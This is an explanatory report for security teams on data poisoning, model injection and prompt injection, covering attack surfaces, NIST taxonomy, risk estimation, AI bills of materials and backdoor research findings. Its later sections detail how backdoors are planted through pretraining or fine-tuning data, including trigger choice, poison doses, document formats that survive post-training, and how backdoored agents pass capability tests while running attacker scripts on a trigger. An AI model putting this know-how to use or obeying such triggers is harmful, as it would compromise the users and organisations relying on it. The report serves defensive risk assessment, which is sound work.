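# Data poisoning, model injection and other cyber threats amplified by AI: how they work and how security teams can rank them

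## What data poisoning and model injection are

Data poisoning means tampering with the data that an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns from, or that it looks up or remembers while running, so that the system behaves as the attacker wants. In this report, model injection means getting a model file that contains malicious code or altered weights into an organisation's systems. Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves.

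Data poisoning and model injection both exploit the fact that a machine learning model gets its behaviour from examples, rather than from rules that programmers write and a reviewer can read. Anyone who controls some of those examples, or the file of numbers that training produces, can influence what the system later does. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against a tool that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against a spam filter.

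A company may run a model that another firm trained on text from many websites, connect it to internal documents and let it send email. Its security team needs to know where an attacker could get in before it can decide how much attention poisoning and model injection deserve compared with ransomware, fraud and unpatched software.

### From web page to working assistant

An insurer that wants an assistant to answer staff questions about claims, open case files and draft letters will almost certainly use a model that another developer has pretrained. Pretraining is the first stage of training, on very large collections of text, much of it scraped from the web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights would need about 11 trillion tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) to make the best use of its computing budget, and no team of people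 can read that much. An attacker does not have to break into anything to reach this text. Some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and change what they serve.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it first on example instructions with good answers, then on human ratings of the model's answers. Developers sometimes collect these examples and ratings from large numbers of people, and any contributor could submit malicious ones.

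The developer then saves the weights to a file, often with supporting code, and offers it for download or sale. An attacker can alter the file before it reaches the customer, or publish a malicious model designed to attract downloads. Depending on the file format, malicious code in the file can run on the computer that loads it. Altered weights change the model's outputs and actions but do not affect the computer itself.

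The insurer downloads the model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Here the dataset is several years of claims correspondence, including many letters written by outsiders. *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), assumes that organisations repeat this step continuously or periodically with data from daily operations. If the insurer does so, what a claimant types into a form this month may be training data next month. Fine-tuning on clean data does not reliably undo earlier tampering. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which hidden behaviour in a pretrained model survived a customer's fine-tuning, and others in which it survived additional safety training.

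Finally the insurer deploys the model. It adds retrieval-augmented generation, a system that looks up documents and gives them to the model to answer from. It also connects tools, which make the model an agent, meaning that it can run commands, send messages or change files. Now an attacker needs only to place text where the system will find it, such as in a shared folder or an incoming email. Instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel, a flaw that Vassilev and colleagues compare to the one behind decades of database attacks. This flaw makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, a model reads text with hidden instructions while running and follows them as if they came from its user or operator. An assistant that only answers questions will then give a bad answer, while one with tools may send the letter.

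Kiribuchi and colleagues divide this path into a training environment and an operation environment, which matters for cleanup. Deleting a poisoned document from the insurer's shared folder usually fixes the retrieval system, provided that no copy remains in the agent's memory, but it doesn't fix a model that has already trained on the document.

### Three aims of data poisoning

An attacker who can tamper with data may want to degrade the model overall, steer a few chosen answers, or plant a backdoor.

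NIST calls the general kind "availability poisoning." The 2008 attack on spam filters is a clear example. The researchers built training emails labeled "spam" that contained long runs of words common in legitimate mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and blocked so many real messages that it was no longer much use. Teams tend to notice this kind of damage because it lowers the accuracy they already track.

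Targeted poisoning changes a model's output for only a small number of inputs. With a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), the simplest method is to add mislabeled examples of the case the attacker cares about. With a language model, the attacker might target questions about one company or product. Average accuracy barely changes, and Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

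A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger, which may be a word, a string or a situation. The first published example, from 2017, involved image classifiers. Researchers pasted a small patch onto some training images and changed the labels of those images to a category of their choosing. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that category and then misclassified any picture that contained the patch. In a language model, the trigger could be a phrase that switches off the safety restrictions. The attacker normally has to plant the behaviour and then get the trigger into the model's input, though the second step is unnecessary if the trigger occurs in ordinary use.

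The distinction between steering and backdoors is less clear for language models than for image classifiers. Vassilev and colleagues themselves describe targeted poisoning that affects queries containing a trigger word. Defenders need to know whether the bad behaviour appears on inputs that their organisation's own tests would include, because testing can find a wrong answer to a common question but will probably miss behaviour that depends on a string nobody thought to try.

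### The phrase "model injection"

"Model injection" has no standard definition. It is missing from NIST's 2025 index of attacks and from the eleven attack types that Kiribuchi and colleagues list. Some writers use it to mean prompt injection and others poisoning. NIST comes closest to the term when it describes model poisoning, in which an attacker modifies a trained model "to inject malicious functionality into it".

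The loose usage causes practical problems because the defences have little in common. A prompt injection leaves the model file unchanged, so scanning files will not find it. Filtering incoming text will not stop a malicious model file from running code when an engineer loads it. A buyer whose supplier promises protection against "model injection" should ask whether the product inspects model files, incoming text or both.

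Even with the narrower sense, the two categories overlap in one case. Suppose an attacker plants text on the web, an honest developer trains a model on it, and the insurer downloads that model. The insurer then holds a file whose weights encode the behavior the attacker wanted. It makes sense to classify the attack by where the attacker intervened. This case is data poisoning because the attacker touched only the data. It would be model injection if the attacker had edited the weights, or built and published the model. Without such a rule, a security team will count the same event twice.

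### Where NIST's taxonomies place the two attacks

The 2025 taxonomy first separates predictive AI, such as spam filters and fraud scores, from generative AI, which produces text, images or code. It then sorts attacks by what they violate, with five headings for generative AI: availability, integrity (the system produces what the attacker wants), privacy, misuse and the supply chain. Data poisoning comes under both availability and integrity because it can be used to attack either. Model poisoning by a supplier has its own entry under the supply chain. Each attack has an identifier that a team can cite in its records.

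The table matches the terms used here with the entries in the two guides.

| What the attacker tampers with | Entry in Vassilev and colleagues | Entry in Kiribuchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data poisoning (NISTAML.013), backdoor poisoning (.023), targeted poisoning (.024) | Data poisoning |
| Documents that a running system retrieves | Indirect prompt injection (.015) | Prompt injection |
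| Weights in a model file | Model poisoning (.051) | Model poisoning |
| Code in a model file | Model poisoning (.051), in the text of the entry | Code injection |

Two rows need explaining. The definition of data poisoning used here includes documents that a running system looks up, whereas NIST treats an attacker's control of such documents as a route to indirect prompt injection. A document that contains false facts but no instructions does not fit the NIST label well, though it may do just as much harm. For the row on code, Kiribuchi and colleagues find no NIST entry that corresponds to code injection. NIST's text on supply-chain model poisoning does mention malicious code from suppliers, but only in passing, and the Japanese guide is right that the subject deserves its own entry. By 2025, MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacker techniques against AI, listed techniques covering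 unsafe model files and malicious payloads that attackers insert into models.

Kiribuchi and colleagues also complain that NIST's scheme lists some attacks more than once. Model poisoning alone has three identifiers, depending on the type of system and the attacker's objective. They sort by technique, which gives a shorter list and suits a team that wants each threat to appear once. NIST's scheme is better for tracing consequences. Anyone who copies its identifiers should check them against the body of the NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues, because NIST has flagged an error on the page where the index begins.

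Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy also classifies attackers by what they control. Poisoning a training set requires control of some of the training data, model poisoning requires the ability to change a model's weights, and indirect prompt injection requires control of a document or web page that the system will read. This classification bears more directly on likelihood, because far more people can send a company an email than can alter a model file on its way there.

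NIST released a draft successor to the 2025 edition on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) keeps the title and the arrangement by type of method, stage of the life cycle and attacker. According to NIST (2026), the new edition concentrates on attacks against agents and adds a separate index for them. Until NIST settles the final text, the 2025 identifiers are safer to cite.

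The draft uses the term "SI systems", where SI stands for "super intelligence" and is only a new name for AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order takes its definition from the existing statute on AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set, including a spam filter. The term is easy to misread because the technology industry usually uses it for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that legal definitions of AI remain unchanged for now. Agencies have mostly complied, but Giella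 found both terms on the same government web pages, so a team searching for federal guidance should try both.

### AI as the attacker's tool and AI as the target

People who say that AI "amplifies" cyber threats may mean that attackers use AI as a tool, for instance to write convincing phishing messages or to find flaws in software. The victim of such an attack need not own any AI. They may instead mean that an organisation's own AI system is the target, as in data poisoning and model injection.

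US policy makes much the same distinction. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 that directs agencies to harden government infrastructure against AI-enabled risks and to work with the private sector on the security of AI. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 400 participants, distinguishes cyberattacks on AI systems from harms caused by misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. Companies also need to plan for malfunctions, but these have no attacker and need different estimates.

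A single incident can involve AI as both target and tool. An attacker might use one language model to write the documents that poison another. An agent that follows an injected prompt becomes the attacker's tool as well as the target, working inside the victim's network with the victim's permissions.

The distinction determines where a threat goes in the risk register, which lists an organisation's risks with an estimate, an owner and a chosen response for each. Phishing with AI-written messages belongs in the existing row for phishing, with a higher estimate if the evidence supports it. Poisoning of a retrieval system needs a new row, which a company without a retrieval system can leave out.

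### Likelihood, impact and expected annual loss

Vassilev and colleagues describe risk as a combination of how far a possible event threatens an organisation and how severe the outcome would be. Likelihood, for present purposes, is how often an organisation should expect a successful attack in a year. It has two parts, the number of attempts and the chance that any one of them succeeds. Impact is the loss from a success, in money, including recovery work, interrupted business and legal costs. Multiplying them gives the expected annual loss:

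Expected annual loss = attempts per year × chance that one succeeds × loss if it does

If attackers make 20 attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success, and each success causes a $500,000 loss, the expected loss is 20 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $200,000 a year.

Readers of AI security research most easily misread the middle term. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's chosen behaviour appears, and they often measure it with the poison already in place. A real attacker must first get the poison in, and the behaviour must then cause a loss. If an attack works in 90% of laboratory trials but only one attempt in a hundred gets the poison in, the chance that the behaviour appears is 0.9%, and the chance of a loss is lower still if the behaviour sometimes does no damage.

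Expected annual loss is also an average, so it can be the same for frequent small losses and rare large ones. A single attempt a year with a 1% chance of success and a $20 million loss also comes to $200,000. In the first example, the company would suffer a loss in about one year in three, if the attempts are independent, and would probably absorb it. The loss in the second would almost never happen but might close the business. Vassilev and colleagues decline to advise on how much of either risk a company should accept, because that depends too much on the organisation and the use. Senior management makes that decision, which is one reason Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a NIST draft, wants technology risk registers to feed into the risk profile of the whole enterprise.

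## Working out which attacks can reach an organisation

A security team doesn't need to estimate the expected annual loss from an attack that has no way in. Its first task is therefore to list the AI systems in use and, for each one, the points where an outsider could introduce data, instructions or a model file. Most UK businesses have no list of critical assets to build on. In the government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 29% of businesses had one, though 70% of large businesses did. Of the businesses that used AI or were considering it, 24% had security practices to manage its risks.

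### Six ways of using AI

The table below covers six common uses. A hosted model runs on the supplier's computers, and the customer sends it text over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. "Nobody" in the third column means neither the organisation nor a supplier decides what appears at that point, as with a public web page or an incoming email.

| Use of AI | Attacks with a way in | Who controls the entry point | What the organisation can check |
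|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a hosted model | Poisoned training data or altered weights at the supplier; prompt injection in text that staff paste in | Supplier for training and weights; nobody for the web pages it trained on or for outsiders' text | Contract terms, exact model version, answers to a fixed set of test questions |
| Running a retrieval system | Poisoned documents; prompt injection inside documents | Organisation for internal folders; supplier for bought databases; nobody for web results and email | Who can add or edit documents in each source, and the log of changes |
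| Downloading an open-weight model | Malicious code in the file; altered weights; poisoned data in the publisher's training | Supplier (the publisher and the download site) until download, then the organisation; nobody for web pages the publisher trained on | Publisher's identity, file format, a scan for code, whether the file matches the published one |
| Fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning data, plus whatever came with the base model | Organisation for the choice of data; supplier for the base model; nobody for what outsiders wrote | Where each record came from, who labelled it, what changed since the last run |
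| Training from scratch | Poisoned training data | Organisation for the choice of data; supplier for bought datasets; nobody for web pages and customer records | Sources, collection dates, labelling, unexplained changes in the data |
| Deploying agents | Prompt injection in anything the agent reads; poisoned memory; malicious plug-ins | Nobody for email and web pages; supplier for plug-ins; organisation for permissions and memory | Every tool and permission, what can enter memory, which actions need a person's approval |

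More than one row can apply to the same organisation. An insurer that fine-tunes a downloaded model and lets it send letters has to read three rows, and a fourth if the model looks up information in the claims folder.

A company that only calls hosted models can take malicious code in model files off its list of threats, because the supplier's computers load those files. Poisoned training data must stay on the list, and the company can't inspect the model's weights. It can rerun its test questions whenever the model version changes, but this will miss a backdoor whose trigger isn't in those questions.

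Whether an attack can reach a retrieval system depends mostly on who can write to its sources. If three editors maintain a policy manual, an attacker has to take over an editor's account or recruit an insider to change it, whereas anyone who knows the address of a shared claims mailbox can send text to it. The two sources deserve separate entries even if the same software searches both.

A company that builds a fraud-scoring model from its own records is training from scratch, as large AI laboratories do, but on a small scale. Part of the training data then comes from the people the model scores. A fraudster whose transactions pass as genuine adds mislabelled examples to that data without breaking into anything.

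IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports similar rates of AI security incidents for open-source and vendor deployments. This is a reason to include vendor products in the inventory rather than assume they are safer. The finding is weak evidence about poisoning in particular, because the underlying study counts every kind of attack on AI and covers 602 organisations that had all suffered a breach.

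What a company can do about an attack also depends on who controls the entry point, shown in the third column. It can restrict who edits its own folders and write duties into a supplier's contract. If nobody controls the entry point, the company has to filter incoming text and limit what the system can do with it.

### What to record for each system

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (NCSC-NZ, 2026), joint guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies, divides the AI supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. *AI Supply Chain Integrity* (Hemingway, 2026), a practitioner's blog post, names some smaller parts that are easy to overlook, including tool definitions (the descriptions that tell an agent what each tool does), prompt templates and the benchmarks used for testing, which can make a bad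 model look safe if they are misleading.

A record for one system can still fit on a page. This is what the insurer's claims assistant might look like:

| Field | Example entry | Why the team needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model source and version | Open-weight model from a named publisher, March release, with the download date | To find affected systems if someone reports tampering |
| Datasets | Six years of claims letters for fine-tuning; the claims folder for retrieval | Outsiders wrote much of this text |
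| Adapters | One, from a contractor | An adapter is a small file of extra weights and can carry a backdoor of its own |
| Plug-ins | Email and the payments database | Each one is a way in, a way out or both |
| Permissions | Reads all claims, sends letters, cannot make payments | They limit the damage from a successful attack |
| Decisions that depend on the output | Staff approve claims under $5,000 from its summary alone | They show where a wrong answer becomes a loss |

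A product name doesn't identify which version of a hosted model is running, because the supplier may replace the model and keep the name. Tests run in March may then have covered a model that is no longer in use in June.

Agents also need an entry for the accounts they work under. IBM warns that these accounts often have elevated privileges and are hard to inventory. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), an analysis of the same IBM study, 46% of the breached organisations said they secured such accounts in their AI workflows.

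Filling in the decisions field usually requires talking to the people who use the system, because the IT department may not know that claims handlers have stopped opening the file. If the marketing department uses the same model to draft advertisements, that use needs its own line because an attack would cause different losses, even though the entry points may be the same.

Teams that already follow NIST's Cybersecurity Framework can do this work under its Identify function. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), still a preliminary draft, adapts the framework to AI.

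### AI bills of materials

Suppliers can fill in part of the record. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, and an AI bill of materials also covers models and datasets. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents of an AI bill of materials under seven headings: the bill itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance indicators.

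The fields on models and datasets matter most here. For each model, the bill should list the producer, version, lineage (such as the earlier model it was fine-tuned from) and hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. For each dataset, the bill should list the origin, collection method, processing steps and hash. A data flow field covers the outside services that the system calls. These fields supplement the ordinary software list, whose baseline the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners updated in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

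Under the voluntary G7 list, whoever compiles a bill of materials should write "unknown" if the producer gives no version or they cannot access the model file. A customer compiling a bill for a hosted model will therefore have to write "unknown" for the hash. The working group considered a field for how much a system decides on its own but left it out, so the organisation's own inventory has to record the system's permissions and the decisions that depend on it.

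In practice, a bill is only as complete as the publisher's documentation. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an open-source tool to generate bills from what publishers had posted about 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Each model had more than 100 downloads. The average bill scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, and the best scored 69. Datasets appeared in 39% of the bills, technical limitations in 17% and a safety-risk assessment in 10%. Almost every bill had a description, but only 211 descriptions went beyond placeholder text.

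The tool probably caused some of these gaps. Eleven fields, including intended use, were empty in every bill, and it is hard to believe that none of the thousands of publishers had stated an intended use. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction logic may have influenced which fields appear. Whatever the cause, a buyer may receive a valid bill that contains almost nothing about training data, so someone has to read it field by field.

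Even a full bill of materials can't show that a dataset is clean. A matching hash means that nobody has changed the file since the author computed the hash, so data poisoned before then will still pass the check. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) similarly notes that analysing software dependencies alone will not detect poisoned data. A bill also describes the system on one date, while the documents behind a retrieval system may change every hour.

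Bills of materials are most useful after someone discovers a problem. When researchers report a backdoor in a model, for example, a company with good bills can search for that model and find every system built on it, including fine-tuned descendants if the lineage field is complete. The G7 group says that a bill is not enough by itself and needs to be connected to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

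### Staff who use unapproved AI tools

Supplier documentation will not cover the AI tools that staff adopt without permission, a practice often called "shadow AI". Two 2026 figures put the share of staff who do this at between a quarter and a third, though they cover different groups and measure slightly different things. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports that 27% of government professionals use AI tools their organisation has not sanctioned. Lenovo surveyed 6,000 employees of organisations with at least 1,000 workers. HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports that more than 70% of them used AI every week, and up to a third did so without IT oversight.

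The summary at the top of Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), a press release for the company's annual breach report, gives a higher figure for the use of unapproved AI, at 45% of employees. But the report's own wording, quoted in National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026), is that 45% are regular users of AI "(authorized or not)", so the figure measures AI use in general.

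Two other figures from the same report, Security Point Break (2026), are more useful for an inventory. About 67% of users reached AI services from company devices through non-corporate accounts, which leaves the employer with little control over access or logs even if it permits the tool. At the average company, more than 15% of users had unauthorised AI browser extensions.

Verizon's main concern is that staff paste confidential material, most often source code, into these tools. That is a data leak and belongs in a separate row of the risk register. To assess poisoning and injection, the team needs to know what each tool can reach. A chatbot in a browser tab may give a bad answer about a pasted document. An extension that reads every page and can act in an employee's logged-in accounts is as exposed as an agent. A developer who downloads an open-weight model to a laptop exposes the organisation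 to malicious model files, even if the model isn't in the official inventory.

A written policy will not reveal unapproved AI. ComplexDiscovery suggests checking outbound network traffic, browser data, single sign-on logs and expense claims for AI subscriptions. These sources may miss a free model downloaded last year, so it is worth searching disks for model files too. Only 29% of the organisations in IBM's study ran regular audits for unapproved AI, while the share reporting security incidents that involved it rose from 20% to 43% in a year. IBM studies a different, non-random set of breached companies each year, so the direction of that change is more believable than its size.

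### How inventories go wrong

If a team compiles its inventory by asking each department which chatbots it uses, it will miss the models inside bought software. At the insurer, such software might include the email filter, the fraud-scoring service, the document scanner and a customer database whose supplier added an assistant in the last update. A company that ruled out malicious code in model files because it thought it used only hosted models may discover that its scanner keeps a model file on the company's own server, which puts that attack back on the list.

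In the UK survey, 45% of businesses said that AI was not relevant to them, though some of them presumably use it in spam filters trained on examples. Only 15% of all businesses, and 48% of large ones, had formally reviewed the cyber risks from their immediate suppliers. These reviews matter because supply chain compromises were the most common cause of AI security incidents in IBM's 2025 study, according to ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*.

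Security teams can get much of the missing information by asking each supplier a few questions. Does the product contain a model, and who made it? Where does the model run? Does it learn from customers' data? Can the supplier switch on new AI features without asking the customer?

Another mistake is to list products without their connections. IBM (2026) found that the most common causes of breaches of AI models and applications were compromised programming interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and misconfigured cloud services (also 27%). An assistant that the inventory describes as "answers staff questions" becomes an agent when somebody connects it to the calendar and the mail server, and its row in the exposure table changes too.

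When a supplier will not answer, the team should write "unknown" and keep the attack on its list, since anyone who scores the risks later is likely to assume an empty cell means the attack was ruled out.

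## Poisoned training data

An attack on training data can affect almost every organisation that uses AI, including one that only calls a hosted model. To estimate how likely such an attack is, a security team needs to know how much poisoned data an attacker must supply, how hard it is to get that data into a training set, and whether the effect lasts until someone uses the model. Researchers have measured how much poisoned data is needed for simple attacks on fairly small models. They know much less about how often it would get into a training set and how long its effect would last.

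### How repeated examples create a backdoor

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a passage. It assigns a probability to each possible token, and the training software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely in that context. One odd document barely moves the weights. But if a few hundred documents contain the same unusual string, followed each time by the same kind of text, they push the weights in roughly the same direction, and the model learns to predict that kind of text whenever the string appears.

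Even a million clean pages do little to correct this, because they don't contain the string and so give the model no evidence about what should follow it. A false claim about a well-known company is harder to teach because it competes with everything else the model reads about that company.

Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because their questions don't contain the trigger. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) lists "clean performance", meaning normal behaviour on normal inputs, among the measures of a successful attack. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), some poisoned models answered up to 100% of prompts with gibberish when the trigger was present, but were as fluent as clean models without it. Guessing triggers is unlikely to help, because strings that merely resemble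 the trigger usually don't activate a well-planted backdoor.

### The 250-document result

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measurement of how much poisoned data a backdoor needs. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for making good use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, for eight set-ups in total. They tested each set-up with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

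Each poisoned document consisted of some ordinary text, the trigger and then random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard for a language model to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the share of the largest model's training data was tiny:

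250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%

For the 600-million-parameter model, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the training data. The largest model learned the backdoor from less than a twentieth of that share.

Souly and colleagues then tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German, on a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. But the model needed more of them when many were in the same training batch, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of successive updates and each batch provides only one.

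The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them and to refuse otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the language switch to work more than 80% of the time, whether the full dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The curve they fitted to these runs is

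success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^b)

where n is the size of the dataset and b is the number of poisoned examples. It implies that a hundredfold increase in data raises the number needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. The exact formula deserves little weight, since other curves fit almost as well. Training settings mattered more than dataset size: lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

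Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors at very different speeds. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the language switch faded slowly over at least 1,700 steps of clean training, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. In Llama, when all the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate to nearly zero.

### A backdoor that runs commands

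A model that writes gibberish is a nuisance, and its users would notice. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more damaging attack, in which poisoned training data is meant to make an agent with command-line access to a user's computer download and run a script from an attacker's address. The attacker could change that script at any time without touching the model again.

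The study trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. Each model then went through three stages of post-training on clean data: training on example tasks, training on preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks with checkable results.

The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic. Such paths could occur naturally on that company's machines, so the attacker would not need to deliver a trigger.

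| Model size (weights) | File path, at least one of 32 tries | Rare string, at least one of 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are averages over three runs, which varied widely. For the rare string at 4 billion weights, results ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

Measuring success over 32 tries makes sense if an agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. On a single try, the success rates at 4 billion weights were 50.9% with the file path and 1.8% with the rare string. If every try had an independent 1.8% chance, 32 tries would succeed at least once on about 44% of prompts. The measured rate was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated on a minority of prompts. A team estimating the risk from one exposure should use the single-try rate.

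The format of the poisoned documents mattered as much as the trigger. The figures above come from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example as a note in a technical log. When the documents imitated conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, the attack's success rate with the file path as trigger fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that prose teaches the model a "fact" about what a situation requires, which later training never contradicts, and that training on clean conversations easily overwrites what the model learned from imitated ones.

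Capability tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, and the clean model scored 58.3%. After post-training, both did about equally well on command-line tasks. On prompts without the trigger, the malicious command appeared in at most 0.06% of outputs. Even a developer who knew the trigger could be misled by testing for the backdoor too early. Before post-training, the attack's success rate with the file path as the trigger ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% across the three runs, because the models had not yet learned the agent's format. After the first stage of post-training, it averaged 92.0%.

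### Count or percentage

The amount of poison in a single experiment can be stated as a count of poisoned examples or as a percentage of the training data, but the two lead to different predictions for larger datasets. If success depends on the percentage, an attacker needs ten times as much poison for a dataset ten times as large, whereas the same amount is enough if success depends on the count.

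For a leading model trained on 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% of the dataset is 10 billion tokens. That is about six million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, whereas a fixed count would still be 250 documents.

To tell whether an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or their percentage, researchers have to vary the amount of clean data while keeping the poison fixed. Souly and colleagues varied it from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and their results clearly favour the number for the backdoors they tested. Zhang and colleagues used 100 billion tokens for every model, so their finding that 0.1% was enough for several attacks could not show whether the percentage mattered. The main runs by Hu and colleagues have the same limitation, and the 0.1% they chose to insert doesn't establish a minimum.

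They also ran smaller doses, once each. The table gives success in at least one of 32 tries after all post-training.

| Poisoned documents | Model and training data | Share of data | Trigger | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Five runs, 0.6 to 4 billion weights | 0.00005% to 0.0003% | Both | 0% in all five |
| 2,500 | Three runs, 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights | 0.001% to 0.003% | Both | 0% to 0.1% |
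| 2,500 | 4 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | 0.0005% | Rare string | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6 billion weights, 15 billion tokens | 0.07% | Rare string | 0.6% |
| 50,000 | 1.7 billion weights, 40 billion tokens | 0.025% | Rare string | 20.8% |
| 50,000 | 4 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | 0.01% | Rare string | 0.8% |

Success rates don't consistently rise or fall with either the document count or the percentage. The three runs with 50,000 documents had success rates from 0.6% to 20.8%, with the highest at the middle percentage. Because the attack's results vary so much, single runs can't establish whether the count or the percentage determines success.

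They do show that the figure of 250 doesn't carry over to every backdoor. Document length explains part of the gap. Documents in the newer study averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the earlier study. But 2,500 of them contained about 500,000 tokens, more than in the earlier study, and still had almost no effect. It is also harder to teach a model to run a specific command than to produce gibberish, and Hu and colleagues measured the behaviour after post-training, whereas the 250-document result comes from models that had only been pretrained.

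The two studies are compatible if the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs depends on the behaviour but, for a given behaviour, grows little or not at all with the size of the dataset. This is the most plausible reading, but nobody has tested how the number changes with dataset size for a backdoor that runs commands.

Poison meant to degrade a model generally should be measured as a percentage of the training data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained matched clean and poisoned models and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity approximately followed the power law Δ = C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are fitted constants that depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Poison without a trigger affects the same inputs as clean data, so more clean data dilutes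 it. An attacker would need to poison a substantial part of the dataset to do much harm this way, and the developer would probably notice the damage.

### Fine-tuning data and recorded agent behaviour

Most organisations will never pretrain a large model, but many fine-tune one. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets and come from fewer sources, so a single contributor can supply a meaningful number of examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of backdoors in fine-tuned models, notes that an attack's success often depends on a small number of poisoned examples, in many cases under 1% of the data.

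When an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned records, not their share of the data, spot checks are less useful than they look. Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a model on 200,000 claims letters, 100 of which are poisoned. Staff who read a random 1%, or 2,000 letters, should expect to see one poisoned letter and have a 37% chance of seeing none. They would also have to recognise a poisoned letter when they read it. The insurer should ask how many records one outsider could contribute before anyone noticed, rather than what share of the data might be bad.

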